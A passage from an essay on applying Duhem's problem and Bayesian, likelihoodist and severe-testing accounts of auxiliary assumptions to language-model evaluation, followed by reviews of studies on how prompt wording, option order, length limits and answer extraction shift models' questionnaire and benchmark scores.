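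A defender of the theory also needs to identify a specific fault that would probably make a capable model fail. The figure of 0.8 assumes that a faulty harness usually has this effect, but many faults, such as a slightly odd temperature setting, would not. If the suspected faults would make a capable model fail only 30 per cent of the time, then even with $P(A) = 0.7$ the probability of the theory falls to 0.17 instead of 0.31. "The model read B as the label for the drawer" is therefore a better defence than "the prompt was unusual", provided it is also believable.

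*How to never be wrong* (Gershman, 2018) treats ad hoc hypotheses in the same way, applying the label to hypotheses that were improbable beforehand but would make the awkward result very likely. In 1845 Le Verrier and Adams calculated that an unseen planet would explain irregularities in the orbit of Uranus, and a year later astronomers saw Neptune. Le Verrier then proposed another planet, Vulcan, to explain an oddity in Mercury's orbit. Both proposals would have reconciled Newton's theory with the observations, and it took further evidence to tell which was right. Several astronomers reported seeing Vulcan, but it does not exist, and Einstein's general relativity later explained Mercury's orbit without it.

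### Why the moon did not refute Newton

The least probable premise often doesn't deserve most of the blame, as the philosopher Jon Dorling showed with a case from astronomy. Laplace had calculated that Newton's theory would produce the observed gradual speeding-up of the moon, and astronomers celebrated the agreement. Then Adams found a mistake in the calculation, and once it was corrected, theory and observation disagreed. Most astronomers now considered the same observations a minor embarrassment for Newton's theory rather than a triumph. They gave up the assumption that tidal friction and similar influences on the earth's rotation were too small to matter.

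*Further Illustrations of the Bayesian Solution of Duhem's Problem* (Dorling, 1982) restates an analysis Dorling published in 1979. He gives Newton's theory a prior of 0.9 and the auxiliary assumption about friction a prior of 0.6. If friction was negligible, most rivals of Newton's theory couldn't explain the speeding-up, because their equations, like Newton's, allow no such long-term effect. He estimates that the rivals that could explain it have about 2 per cent of the rivals' total probability.

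The calculation is shorter in *odds*, the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. A prior of 0.9 is odds of 9, and 0.6 is odds of 1.5. If friction was not negligible, the result is equally likely under Newton's theory and its rivals, and Dorling sets that likelihood to 1, since any common factor cancels. Then

$$\text{new odds on } T = \frac{9}{1 + \frac{1}{50} \times 1.5} \approx 8.74$$

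which is a probability of 0.897. The odds on the auxiliary fall by a factor of 500, so its probability drops from 0.6 to 0.003.

Dorling then reverses the priors. If Newton's theory starts at 0.6 and the auxiliary at 0.9, the theory falls only to 0.56, but the auxiliary falls to 0.067. The auxiliary gets nearly all the blame even though it started out more probable. Dorling thinks this is mainly because the rival theories explained the result no better than Newton's did.

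He adds that the same defence is usually irrational in the social sciences, where plausible rival theories are easy to find. Marx predicted that workers' living standards would decline under capitalism, and they rose. Almost every competing theory would have predicted a rise, so blaming an auxiliary doesn't save Marx's theory from serious damage.

A theory that credits a model with a capacity is normally in the same position as Marx's, because its obvious rival, that the model lacks the capacity, predicts failure very well. This is why the theory's probability falls so much in the worked example when the harness is trustworthy. An exception is a test that uses a famous story whose answer a model could repeat from its training text without understanding beliefs. With a working harness, a model should pass this test whether or not it has the capacity, so if a strong model fails, the cause is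 probably a problem with the harness. Suppose the chance of failure with a working harness is 0.05 in both cases, and the other numbers stay as they were with $P(A) = 0.7$. A failure then lowers the probability of the theory only from 0.6 to about 0.57, while confidence in the harness falls from 0.7 to 0.12.

In 2001 the philosopher Michael Strevens proposed a simpler formula, which Gershman uses to explain why people's beliefs survive contrary evidence. For independent $T$ and $A$, it is

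$$P(T \mid F) = \frac{1 - P(A)}{1 - P(A)\,P(T)}\,P(T)$$

With $P(T) = 0.6$ and $P(A) = 0.7$, the formula gives 0.31, the same as the longer calculation. It needs no likelihood estimates because it rests on the assumption that the failure bears on the theory only by ruling out that $T$ and $A$ are both true. Gershman states this assumption as a likelihood of 0 for the failure if both are true and 1 in every other case.

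This assumption can distort the result. With Dorling's priors for the moon, the formula lowers the probability of Newton's theory to 0.78, not 0.897, because it leaves out the fact that protected the theory, which is that its rivals were in trouble too. In a 2005 reply to Strevens, Branden Fitelson and Andrew Waterman objected that his idealisation oversimplifies Duhem's problem. Gershman, following Strevens, thinks that cases in which it breaks down are probably rare. For tests of language models, the formula is a fair approximation when a model without the capacity would almost certainly fail, but it is misleading when such a model might pass by a shortcut.

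### When a pass says little

The same method applies when a model passes. If the harness is certain to work, a model with the capacity passes with probability 0.95 and a model without it passes with probability 0.1. A pass therefore multiplies the odds on the theory by $0.95/0.1 = 9.5$, which raises the theory's probability from 0.6 to 0.93.

Now suppose the extraction rule counts a reply as correct if it contains the word "drawer". The reply "The keys were in the drawer, but Anna will look on the shelf" would pass despite giving the wrong answer. If a model without the capacity passes this test with probability 0.9, the multiplier is only $0.95/0.9 \approx 1.06$, and a pass raises the theory's probability from 0.6 to 0.61. If capable and incapable models were equally likely to pass, the multiplier would be exactly 1, and a pass would leave the theory's probability unchanged, however high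 the score.

A researcher usually doesn't know whether her harness is lenient. If she thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that it is, an incapable model's chance of passing is

$$0.7 \times 0.1 + 0.3 \times 0.9 = 0.34$$

and a pass raises the theory to 0.81. It also raises the chance that the harness is lenient, from 30 to 40 per cent, since lenient harnesses produce more passes.

A harness that obstructs the model has the opposite effect. In the row of the table where $P(A)$ was 0.3, the researcher strongly suspected that the harness prevented correct answers, so the failure was only weak evidence against the theory. Had the model passed in that same harness, the theory's probability would have risen to 0.86, because an obstacle doesn't help a model that lacks the capacity. Researchers therefore have to rule out obstacles before interpreting failures, and leniency before interpreting passes.

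### Where the probabilities come from

The arithmetic is uncontroversial, but critics object to the probabilities that go into it. Mayo (1996), in *Duhem, Kuhn, and Bayes*, calls Dorling's analysis a homework problem in which the Bayesian knows that astronomers blamed the auxiliary and has to find probabilities that lead to that verdict. Swapping the probabilities for $T$ and $A$ gives the opposite verdict with equally correct arithmetic. Mayo accepts that such a calculation can reconstruct what scientists believed, but denies that it shows which hypothesis they were right to blame. She quotes Duhem's remark about a physicist who blames one hypothesis and trusts the rest: "the validity of his conclusion is as great as the validity of his confidence."

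She also finds the particular priors hard to justify. Giving Newton's theory a prior of 0.9 leaves only 0.1 for all its rivals, including those that nobody has thought of. Astronomers already knew how the moon moves, so the calculation requires guessing how probable they would have thought that motion if they had not known it. Hartmann (2024) regards contemporary Bayesianism as a progressive research programme but doubts that Dorling's solution would have impressed Lakatos.

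Dorling answers that a result should count only if it survives reasonable changes in the priors. In the moon example, he estimates that astronomers' confidence in the auxiliary ranged from a little below 0.5 to about 0.99, and his qualitative conclusion holds over that whole range.

In the false-belief example, suppose an enthusiast gives the theory a prior of 0.9, a sceptic gives it 0.3, and both have 0.95 confidence in the harness. After the failure, the enthusiast's probability falls to 0.47 and the sceptic's to 0.04. They still disagree, but the failure has divided both their odds by about 10. If their confidence in the harness were only 0.3, the factor would be about 1.6 for both. The factor depends on $P(A)$ and not on their priors for the theory. They can argue about $P(A)$ by looking at the harness instead of comparing hunches about the model's mind.

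Sober (2004), in *Likelihood, Model Selection, and the Duhem-Quine Problem*, drops the priors and compares only how probable the observation is under each combination of hypothesis and auxiliary. He asks what it could mean to assign an objective probability to Newton's theory given that there are seven planets. If the probability is only one person's degree of belief, he argues, it gives nobody else a reason to blame one premise more than another.

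In his example, a man called Newman takes a tuberculosis test and the result is positive. Nobody knows whether the test kit came from a company in Madison or one in Middleton. Each company has tried its kit on 1,000 people known to have tuberculosis and 1,000 known not to:

| Kit | Positive results among 1,000 people with tuberculosis | Positive results among 1,000 people without |
|---|---|---|
| Madison | 997 | 2 |
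| Middleton | 990 | 5 |

If the kit came from Madison, the positive result favors tuberculosis by 997 to 2, or about 500 to 1. If it came from Middleton, the ratio is 990 to 5, or about 200 to 1. Either way, the result is strong evidence of tuberculosis. It is evidence about the kit only if one knows something about Newman's health, since it would slightly favor Madison if he is ill and favor Middleton by 5 to 2 if he is well. Sober concludes that evidence can bear differently on a hypothesis and an auxiliary assumption. This contradicts the strict reading of Duhem and Quine, on which evidence must bear on both in the same way.

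In the false-belief example, if the harness works, the likelihoods favor "lacks the capacity" over "has it" by 0.9 to 0.05, or 18 to 1. If it doesn't, they favor it by only 0.9 to 0.8, or about 1.1 to 1. The failure counts against the capacity in either case, and this conclusion requires no priors. But 18 to 1 is strong evidence and 1.1 to 1 is almost none, so to judge how strong the evidence is, the researcher again needs to know something about the harness.

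The tuberculosis example has another advantage, because its likelihoods come from people whose state of health the companies already knew. No one has a collection of 1,000 language models known to track beliefs. "The model lacks the capacity" doesn't specify a failure rate either, since a model might guess, repeat the last location in the story or recite a memorised answer, and each habit produces its own rate. Known cases are easier to obtain for the harness. A researcher can ask questions that the model has been shown to answer correctly in plain conversation and see how often the harness scores those answers as wrong. She can also apply the same scoring code to a program that picks A or B at random and see how often the program passes.

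### Good enough for the purpose

So far $A$ has been a claim that is either true or false. In *How to do things with theory*, Dethier argues that most auxiliary assumptions are more like instruments, which we judge by whether they are reliable for the job at hand, not whether they are true. A thermometer that would melt on the sun can still show whether it is freezing outside.

One of his examples is a test of Newton's theory that gravity is universal. Competing theories of gravity implied different shapes for the earth, and so different strengths of gravity at different places. To measure gravity, experimenters found the length of string that gave a pendulum a period of two seconds, and used the equation

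$$a = 4\pi^2\,\frac{l}{T^2}$$

where $a$ is the acceleration, $l$ the length and $T$ (here only) the period. The equation is false, because it ignores how widely the pendulum swings. But with small swings the error is negligible, and Huygens told his experimenters to keep them small. The test could support Newton's theory even though one of its auxiliaries was strictly false.

Population geneticists rely on an even less realistic auxiliary. To test whether carrying two different versions of a gene is an advantage, they calculate how common such carriers would be in an infinite population with no mutation, migration or natural selection. No such population exists, and if the advantage is real, selection is occurring and the calculation must be wrong. The evidence for the advantage is the difference between the calculated and observed figures. Dethier calls the calculation a theoretical control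 group.

A first-token readout, which takes the model's answer from the probabilities of the option symbols, is also an approximation and will sometimes differ from what the model would have written in full. An error of a few points in each score may not matter when one model scores 95 per cent and another 40, but it could determine whether a single model clears a pass mark of 80.

Dethier argues against Bayesians as well as Duhem, since both treat auxiliaries as premises. A Bayesian can accommodate much of his argument by rewording $A$ from "the readout gives the model's answer" to "the readout is accurate enough to separate models above the pass mark from models below it". The new claim can be true even though the readout is imperfect, and it can have a probability. It also makes the check more specific, because she now has to measure the error near the pass mark, not merely show that there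 is one.

### Testing the auxiliaries severely

Mayo proposes assigning the blame by experiment, without using degrees of belief. A *severe test* of a claim is one that would very probably have exposed an error in the claim if there were one. In her view, a failed prediction shows that the theory is wrong only if the auxiliary has passed a sufficiently severe test, because otherwise the evidence hasn't ruled out an error in the auxiliary.

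She distinguishes having positive grounds for blaming an auxiliary from being unable to rule it out. Dorling's figure of 0.003 implies that astronomers had positive grounds for saying that tidal friction mattered. She argues that the moon's motion alone meant only that they could not rule friction out. To blame friction, they would have needed a severe test of the claim that it was responsible.

For the model that chose the shelf, the cause might be the letters A and B. To check, the researcher can write easy questions about where objects are now and ask each one twice, once with letters and once with the words "drawer" and "shelf". If the model answers correctly in words but often picks the wrong letter, she has evidence that the letters are to blame. If it almost never goes wrong over several hundred questions, she can rule out this error and test the next possible cause. Until she has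 either found evidence of the error or ruled it out, Mayo would not have her assign blame. The Bayesian with $P(A) = 0.7$ already gives the theory a probability of 0.31, but on Mayo's account the researcher should draw no conclusion about the model while an assumption about the harness is in doubt.

Some philosophers who share her doubts about the Bayesian solution also question hers. Laudan, in *How about bust?*, calls her treatment more "right-headed" than the Bayesian one, but warns that she risks solving a different problem from Duhem's. Wheeler, in *Error Statistics and Duhem's Problem*, holds that nobody has a well-developed solution.

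Each severe test also has auxiliaries of its own. The easy questions show that the letters didn't mislead the model only if the model handles letters the same way after a short question as after a long story about Anna and Ben. The researcher can test this too, by putting the easy questions at the end of the long stories, but she has to stop testing at some point. The Bayesian calculation can help her choose when to stop. Suppose she thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that the letters misled the model and a 1 per cent chance that the extraction rule misread its answers. If either fault would make a capable model fail, testing the letters could change her verdict on the theory far more often than testing the extraction rule.

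## Experiments on prompt wording and answer options

A researcher who suspects that the letters A and B affected a model's answers can replace them with numbers and run the test again. Since 2023, several groups have systematically varied the option symbols, the order of the options, the instructions or the wording of the items, and recorded how much the answers changed. In Meehl's terms, they are testing instrumental auxiliaries. Most of these groups use personality questionnaires, which have no answer key.

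### Early findings on templates, option order and forced choice

Gupta and colleagues gave their three templates to ChatGPT and to three Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets). The questionnaire had 300 items, 60 for each trait. They then repeated the test with the options, or the meaning of the scale, reversed. ChatGPT's average extraversion scores on the scale from 1 to 5 were:

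| Template | Original order | Reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Statement about "you", lettered options | 4.57 | 4.02 |
| Description of another person, numbered options | 3.22 | 3.72 |
| Bare score from 1 to 5 | 2.47 | 3.60 |

A researcher would have called ChatGPT highly extraverted using only the lettered template, but slightly introverted using only the bare score. Gupta and colleagues ran 30 statistical comparisons between pairs of prompts for each model. The difference was significant in 29 of them for ChatGPT, 26 for the 13-billion-parameter model, 24 for the 7-billion model and 19 for the 70-billion model.

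The templates differ in symbols, punctuation, wording and the position of the item, so it is unclear from the scores which of these mattered. The bottom row of the table also has two possible explanations. Its two scores add up to 6.07, and the sums for the other four traits are between 5.90 and 6.17. The expected sum is 6 if ChatGPT ignored the reversal of the scale and gave the same digits as before, and the scoring then corrected for the reversal. It is also 6 if ChatGPT followed the reversed scale but the scoring mistakenly did not correct for it.

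Option order also had a large effect on answers to survey questions. Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2024), in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, put questions from the US Census Bureau's American Community Survey to 43 models. The models tended to favor whichever option was labeled A. When the researchers randomized the order to remove any advantage of position, the responses of both large and small models moved toward an even spread across the options, so much of the apparent pattern in the answers had come from how the options were laid out.

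Researchers often add an instruction that forces the model to choose an option, because otherwise it may discuss the question without choosing one. Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, studied such instructions with a popular online test of political views. They found that models gave different answers when forced to choose than when they could respond freely. This is evidence against the assumption that a forced choice reflects the same attribute as a free answer.

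Newer models also leave many personality items unrated when the prompt lets them. *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* gave nine commercial models from 2025 and 2026 a template that allowed "N/A". The program sent each item up to five times, stopping when the model returned a valid rating. Even so, about 25 per cent of the extraversion items on a Big Five questionnaire ended without a rating. Across all items, the unrated share ranged from 2 per cent for Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite to 38 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2. Items about dominance or sadistic impulses almost always got a rating. The unrated items include refusals and unreadable output as well as deliberate N/A answers, so the cause may differ between models. Without the N/A option, many of these items would have received ratings indistinguishable from the rest.

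### How far equivalent prompts move an answer

A statistically significant difference between two templates may still be small compared with the differences the questionnaire is supposed to detect. Schwager and colleagues therefore varied the relevant and the irrelevant parts of the prompt in the same experiment. They gave 13 open-weight models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters the Big Five Inventory and the Short Dark Triad, a questionnaire about narcissism, manipulativeness and psychopathy.

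A rating should change with the persona but not with the other four components of the prompt, which were the wording of the persona, the task instruction, the wording of the item and the option symbols. The five personas were invented people from a public collection of character descriptions. One of them, Antonia Crockett, is a 28-year-old DIY enthusiast who likes street photography and yoga and sometimes puts off her financial reviews. Each of the other four components had five supposedly equivalent versions, which makes $5^4 = 625$ prompts for one persona and one item.

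Schwager and colleagues used a first-token readout, so each prompt produced a probability for every rating from 1 to 5. To compare two such distributions they used the *1-Wasserstein distance*. If the probabilities are piles of sand on the five points of the scale, the distance is the least work that turns one set of piles into the other, where work is the amount of sand times the number of points it travels. On a five-point scale it can be calculated as

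$$W_1(P,Q) = \sum_{k=1}^{4} \left| F_P(k) - F_Q(k) \right|$$

where $F(k)$ is the probability of a rating of $k$ or lower.

In the invented distribution from the beginning, the ratings 1 to 5 have probabilities of 0.05, 0.10, 0.25, 0.40 and 0.20. Suppose a different instruction changes them to 0.10, 0.20, 0.25, 0.35 and 0.10. The cumulative probabilities differ by 0.05, 0.15, 0.15 and 0.10, so the distance is 0.45 of a scale point. The average rating falls by the same amount, from 3.6 to 3.15. The distance can also be above zero when the average doesn't change. If all the probability is on 3 under one prompt and split evenly between 2 and 4 under another, the average is 3 both times but the distance is 1. Many other measures of distance would treat a shift from "agree" to "strongly agree" as no smaller than a shift from "agree" to "strongly disagree", which makes little sense for an ordered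 scale.

For every persona and item, Schwager and colleagues averaged the distance over all pairs of the 625 prompts. A model that ignored everything irrelevant would score 0. One that picked a random rating for each prompt, and put all its probability on it, would score about 1.6. On the Big Five Inventory, the averages for the smallest and largest model in each family were:

| Family | Smallest model | Largest model |
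|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.82 (1 billion parameters) | 0.58 (8 billion) |
| Qwen3 | 1.05 (0.6 billion) | 0.58 (14 billion) |
| Ministral-3 | 0.50 (3 billion) | 0.59 (14 billion) |
| Gemma-4 | 0.54 (E2B version) | 0.64 (E4B version) |

Switching between supposedly equivalent prompts moved the answer by about half a point to one point on the response scale. The shifts were similar or larger on the Short Dark Triad in nearly every model. Larger Llama and Qwen models answered more consistently than small ones, but in the Ministral and Gemma families the smallest model was the most consistent.

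To find out which components were responsible, Schwager and colleagues changed one at a time. In almost all the models, changing the task instruction or the option symbols affected the answers more than rewording the persona or the item. Qwen models were especially sensitive to the instruction and Llama models to the symbols. Some components had almost no effect on the 1-billion-parameter Llama model, but the researchers attribute this to the model's failure to process them at all, so a small effect is not always a good sign.

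### Comparing the prompt with the persona

A shift of half a point would matter less if changing the persona moved the answers by three points. To make this comparison, Schwager and colleagues divided the total variation among the five components, using a method that needs only the distances between distributions. For each model and item there are $N = 3{,}125$ combinations of persona and prompt. The total variation is

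$$SS_T = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i<j} d_{ij}^2$$

where $d_{ij}$ is the Wasserstein distance between combinations $i$ and $j$. For ordinary numbers, this gives the familiar sum of squared deviations from the mean. Next, they calculate how much variation remains among combinations that share the same version of a component $k$, such as the same option symbols. With $n_\ell$ combinations for version $\ell$,

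$$SS_W(k) = \sum_{\ell}\frac{1}{n_\ell}\sum_{i<j \in \ell} d_{ij}^2 \qquad\text{and}\qquad R_k^2 = \frac{SS_T - SS_W(k)}{SS_T}$$

$R_k^2$ is the share of the variation that goes away when the component stays fixed. A toy case with two personas, two sets of symbols and a model that is always certain of its rating shows how it works:

| | Numbers | Letters |
|---|---|---|
| Persona 1 | 5 | 3 |
| Persona 2 | 4 | 2 |

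The squared distances between the six pairs of ratings add up to 20, so the total sum of squares is $SS_T = 20/4 = 5$. The two ratings within each persona differ by 2, so the within-persona sum of squares is $4/2 + 4/2 = 4$, and persona accounts for $(5-4)/5 = 0.2$ of the variation. The two ratings within each set of symbols differ by 1, so the within-set sum of squares is $1/2 + 1/2 = 1$, and the symbols account for $(5-1)/5 = 0.8$ of the variation.

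The *artifact share of explained variation* is the part that belongs to the irrelevant components:

$$\text{ASV} = \frac{\sum_{k \in A} R_k^2}{\sum_{k \in A} R_k^2 + R_{\text{baseline}}^2}$$

$A$ is the set of four irrelevant components, and "baseline" is the persona. In the toy case, the share is $0.8/(0.8+0.2) = 80$ per cent. When the share is above 50 per cent, the choice of prompt influences the answer more than the persona does.

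In most of the 13 models, most items exceeded that mark. In models with less than about a billion parameters, the persona explained almost nothing. Its share grew as model size increased toward 14 billion parameters, but even at that size some items had an artifact share above 50 per cent. On the Short Dark Triad, the median item in most models had an artifact share of 80 to 100 per cent.

The artifact share depends on how much the personas differ, as well as on how inconsistent the model's answers are. If five personas would give nearly the same answer to "is talkative", the persona's share will be small even if the model interprets every description perfectly. Antonia's yoga and photography are weak evidence of her extraversion and even weaker evidence of whether she manipulates people. Schwager and colleagues acknowledge that their personas may contain too little information about the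 traits, and that this could have exaggerated the artifact shares. It probably affected the Short Dark Triad results most.

Both the numerator and the denominator of the formula also omit variation that no single component explains. For example, an instruction to answer "in a way that matches your description" might strengthen the persona's influence while another instruction weakens it. The researchers report that such interactions account for a large part of the total variation.

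The first-token readout is another limitation. Most models put 10 to 15 per cent of their probability on words that were not among the options, and the larger Ministral models put over 30 per cent there. The 8-billion Qwen model put only about 0.1 per cent there, yet its answers still moved by 0.63 of a point, so missing probability can't fully explain the shifts. A model can also put all its probability on valid symbols and still write something different when it answers at length, but the experiment did not test this. It also did not include large commercial models or reversed options.

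### Evidence from larger and newer models

In *Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements*, Tosato, Helbling and colleagues (2026) found that language models' scores were about as unstable on questionnaires adapted to them as on questionnaires written for humans. Wording that assumes human experiences, such as dinners or meetings, is therefore unlikely to be the main cause of the instability. They collected more than two million responses from 25 open models with between 1 billion and 685 billion parameters. Instability persisted across that range, so it is not confined to the small models that Schwager and colleagues used.

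Sandhan, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *CAPE*, measured how often a model gave an item exactly the same score under three versions of the prompt. They used 120 personality items and seven models released before 2025. The models wrote out their answers at a temperature of 0. For four of the models the percentages of items with three identical scores were:

| Model | Option order varied | Instruction varied | Item wording varied |
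|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8.3 | 39.2 | 55.0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 32.5 | 13.3 | 46.7 |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 54.2 | 43.3 | 54.2 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 45.0 | 52.5 | 54.2 |

Three ratings picked at random would all match 4 per cent of the time, so the smallest Llama model did little better than chance when the option order changed. Larger Llama models scored items more consistently when the options were reordered, but not when the instructions changed. The largest model still gave different scores to nearly half the items. GPT-4-Turbo's three scores matched on only 84 per cent of items even when nothing changed, so part of its disagreement is unrelated to the prompt.

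Sandhan and colleagues then kept the earlier questions and answers in the conversation, as a real chat would. Agreement between GPT-4-Turbo's answers under different option orders rose from 45 to 91 per cent, but agreement under different instructions fell from 52.5 to 32.5 per cent. A model may become more consistent when it can see the history because it copies its earlier answers. When the researchers changed every earlier answer to the middle option, Gemini-1.5-Flash and the smallest Llama model chose the middle option from then on.

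Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, examined tests meant to show which culture's values a model shares. They checked the assumption that this cultural alignment is a property of the model and not a product of the test's design, and found that the results were highly unstable across presentation formats.

The nine-model study of September 2026 compared two prompts that differ far less than the templates in most earlier work. One begins "You are now completing the", followed by the questionnaire's name, and the other begins "Please complete the following". They also differ in whether they ask the model to "decide" or "indicate" how accurately an item describes it. Both give the same rules about AI identity, safety and output format. Each model took seven questionnaires, in English and Chinese, five times with each prompt. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4-mini changed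 their ratings relatively little, while other models changed more, some of them mainly in one language. Ratings of moral values shifted the most, and those for sadistic impulses and attitudes to dominance were comparatively stable. Most differences between models remained when the prompt changed.

These shifts may not all come from the wording. The researchers ran one prompt in April 2026 and the other in late June, and companies can update a model without changing its name. The researchers say the comparison mixes the effect of wording with possible changes in the models. Running both prompts in the same week, in random order, would have separated the two effects.

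### Why reversing the options sometimes changes little

Huang and colleagues tried 2,500 combinations of questionnaire instructions, items, languages, option labels and option orders, according to *Humanizing LLMs* (2025), a survey of psychological measurement with language models. Sandhan and colleagues cite the study as finding the tests largely robust to such changes.

*AuAu* (Einwiller, Klabunde and Lemmerich, 2026), a benchmark of authoritarian attitudes, gave a similar result. The researchers put statements from 15 human questionnaires, such as "the country needs law and order instead of more civil rights", to 17 models from China, Europe, Russia and the United States, ten times each. The main score is the percentage of responses that take the authoritarian side. When the options were reversed, the average change across models was +0.03 (95 per cent confidence interval −0.06 to 0.13).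 The paper doesn't give a unit, but if this is a share of responses, the change is three percentage points, while the models' rates ranged from 18 to over 50 per cent. Models with high rates in one order also had high rates in the other (a correlation of 0.93).

This seems to contradict Gupta and colleagues and Sandhan and colleagues, who reversed the options, though some of the disagreement comes from how each study averages its results. It does not directly contradict Schwager and colleagues, because they never reversed the options.

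Suppose that reversing the options raises every rating by half a point. The extraversion score then rises by half a point on "is talkative" and falls by half a point on the reverse-keyed "is reserved". With five items of the first type and three of the second, as on the Big Five Inventory, the scale score changes by

$$\frac{5 \times 0.5 - 3 \times 0.5}{8} = 0.125$$

A measure of distance for each item, like that of Schwager and colleagues, would be 0.5, while the average score, which is closer to what Einwiller and colleagues report, would hardly change. Einwiller and colleagues note that their score has this protection because the human questionnaires include statements worded in both directions. Their score also does not change when an answer shifts from "agree" to "strongly agree", because both count as agreement.

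An average across models can also hide changes in individual models' scores, if some rise and others fall. The correlation of 0.93 limits how much of this can have happened. In a separate test, where models answered at length and other models judged their answers, the average change was again only 0.03, this time downward, but the correlation dropped to 0.73, which leaves more room for such changes. The stability that Einwiller and colleagues found is still reassuring for comparing models or measuring the average level of authoritarian answers, but less so for interpreting a model's answer to a single item.

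Averaging doesn't explain everything, because Gupta and colleagues averaged their extraversion scores over 60 items, and reversing the scale still moved one score from 2.47 to 3.60. Part of that change may come from scoring, as the sums near 6 suggest. The age of the models may also matter, since Gupta and colleagues tested models from 2022 and 2023, while Einwiller and colleagues included recent ones such as Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5 mini.

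Model size seems to explain some of the disagreement. *Persona Non Grata* (2026), which gave personas to models taking multiple-choice tests, reports less instability in larger models on all its measures, though it tested none above 14 billion parameters. But ChatGPT, the largest model Gupta and colleagues tested, was the least consistent. Ministral models did not improve with size, and GPT-5.4-mini was about as steady as GPT-5.4. How a model of a given size is trained probably matters too, although none of these experiments isolates that effect.

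The type of item may also explain the difference in stability. Most models will reject a statement endorsing cruelty however it is worded, which would explain why the sadism questionnaire was so stable in the nine-model study. "Is talkative" has no such obvious answer for a chatbot, so small cues in the prompt can more easily change the response. But the Short Dark Triad also contains statements about unpleasant behavior, and it was no more stable than the Big Five Inventory in the experiment by Schwager and colleagues. Their models were small and played personas, while Einwiller and colleagues tested each model's default answers. Comparing the same items with and without a persona would show how much of the difference is due to role-play.

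The studies also scored answers differently. In the worked example of a 0.45-point shift, 4 remained the most probable rating, so recording only the most probable rating would have shown no change. With different numbers, a tiny shift could turn a 3 into a 4, and the same method would exaggerate it. Some researchers therefore argue that the scoring method inflates the apparent sensitivity to prompts. Scoring can't explain the whole disagreement, because the studies by Sandhan and colleagues and by Einwiller and colleagues both used written answers and got very different results.

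*LMLPA* (2024) asked GPT-4-Turbo open-ended questions with a list of frequency words, then asked them again with the list reversed. When asked to what extent its text could seem disrespectful, the model first wrote that it would "never" generate such text. With the list reversed, it wrote that it would "always" try to be respectful. The two answers mean nearly the same thing, but a program that looked only for the frequency word would have scored them at opposite ends of the scale.

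### Whether the prompts really mean the same

All these experiments make an auxiliary assumption of their own, that the different versions of a prompt are semantically equivalent. If the versions differ in meaning, a different answer isn't evidence of instability. Someone who rates herself 4 on "is talkative" and 3 on "often talks a great deal" may be consistent. A difference in scores is therefore evidence that at least one of two claims is false: that the versions are equivalent, or that the model has a stable trait.

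Some of the published variants are hard to accept as equivalent to the originals. Sandhan and colleagues used GPT-4 to rewrite "Worry about things" as "Have anxiety about situations", which sounds more like a clinical condition. They also replaced "Strongly agree" with "Perfectly Compatible". In Schwager and colleagues' experiment, Antonia merely procrastinates about her finances in the original text, but one rewritten version has her balancing "the heavy weight of economic pressure". A person with money troubles might well answer an item about worrying differently. The task instructions also vary, and one version contains a sample question about liking to spend time with others, which could prime the model for sociability before the item appears.

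Schwager and colleagues concede that nobody can exhaustively verify that prompt variants are equivalent. They reply that the variants whose equivalence is in doubt, rewordings of the persona or the item, changed the answers least for most combinations of model and item. Most of the effect came from changes to the instructions, whose equivalence they call "close to definitional", and to the option symbols, which have no psychological content.

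The reply works well for the symbols, since it is hard to see why a talkative person should become less talkative when the options run from A to E instead of from 1 to 5. It is weaker for the instructions, because asking how much a statement applies to "you" is slightly different from asking whether "you" agree with it, and the sample question is a real difference in content. The small effect of the rewritten persona also has a less reassuring possible explanation. If a model's answers barely change when Antonia is given money troubles, the model may be making little use of her description.

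*A Comparative Study of Large Language Models and Human Personality Traits* (2025) presented the same personality items in three different ways and took the changes in the models' scores as a sign that models and humans differ in how they understand the core meaning of the questionnaire. This interpretation assumes that the three versions share the same core meaning.

Schwager and colleagues partly avoid the problem by defining equivalence as "what researchers might realistically design", so two instructions are equivalent if either could have appeared in a published study. The experiment then measures how much a score depends on which research group ran the test. This is useful to know even if the instructions differ in meaning, because a reader who sees only the final score can't tell which instruction produced it. But the result describes research practice and doesn't show that the model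 gave inconsistent answers to the same question.

Researchers who must choose one template sometimes pick the one that yields the most usable answers. Schelb, Garcia and colleagues (2025), in *R.U.Psycho?*, compared a template written as if for a person, one with extra instructions for language models, and one that also demanded a machine-readable format. With a rule-based check, the share of answers that matched no option fell from 2.0 to 1.5 to 1.2 per cent. This is a sensible reason to prefer the last template, but it doesn't show that the ratings are right.

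A researcher could better test equivalence by giving each of the five instructions to a different random group of people and measuring how much the ratings differ between groups. If they hardly differ, the wordings are equivalent for human readers, and a half-point shift in a model needs another explanation. If they also differ by half a point, the model is responding to a difference that people notice too. Schwager and colleagues had no human comparison group, so their figures can't distinguish these cases. The comparison would need only a few hundred volunteers and a 44-item questionnaire.

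## Experiments on decoding settings and answer extraction

Two prompts that look equivalent may differ slightly in meaning. Experiments on decoding settings and answer extraction have less of this problem, because a researcher can send a model the same text twice and change only the length limit, the software or the rule for extracting the answer. If the score changes, the wording of the question can't be the reason. Most of these experiments use mathematics problems and multiple-choice exams, which have answer keys, and only a few use psychological scales.

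### Length limits and reasoning mode

Most programs that run a language model stop it after a set number of tokens. In *Inference for Reasoning Models*, a book self-published on the preprint server arXiv, Verma (2026) varied this limit and kept the rest of the harness fixed. The experiment tested Qwen3-8B (8 billion parameters) on GSM8K, a set of 1,319 school mathematics problems.

| Limit (tokens) | Correct (%) | Answers that hit the limit (%) |
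|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.08 | 100 |
| 64 | 2.27 | 100 |
| 256 | 51.55 | 59.2 |
| 512 | 92.04 | 3.0 |
| 1,024 | 93.18 | 0.2 |

With a limit of eight tokens, the model never finished an answer, as the last column shows, and it got one problem right. Someone who saw only that score would conclude that it can't do school mathematics. In a separate run, raising the limit further to 4,096 tokens changed only 7 of the 1,319 answers and improved none. The assumption that the limit leaves enough room is therefore easy to check. Verma recommends raising the limit on a separate sample of questions until almost every answer finishes and the score levels off.

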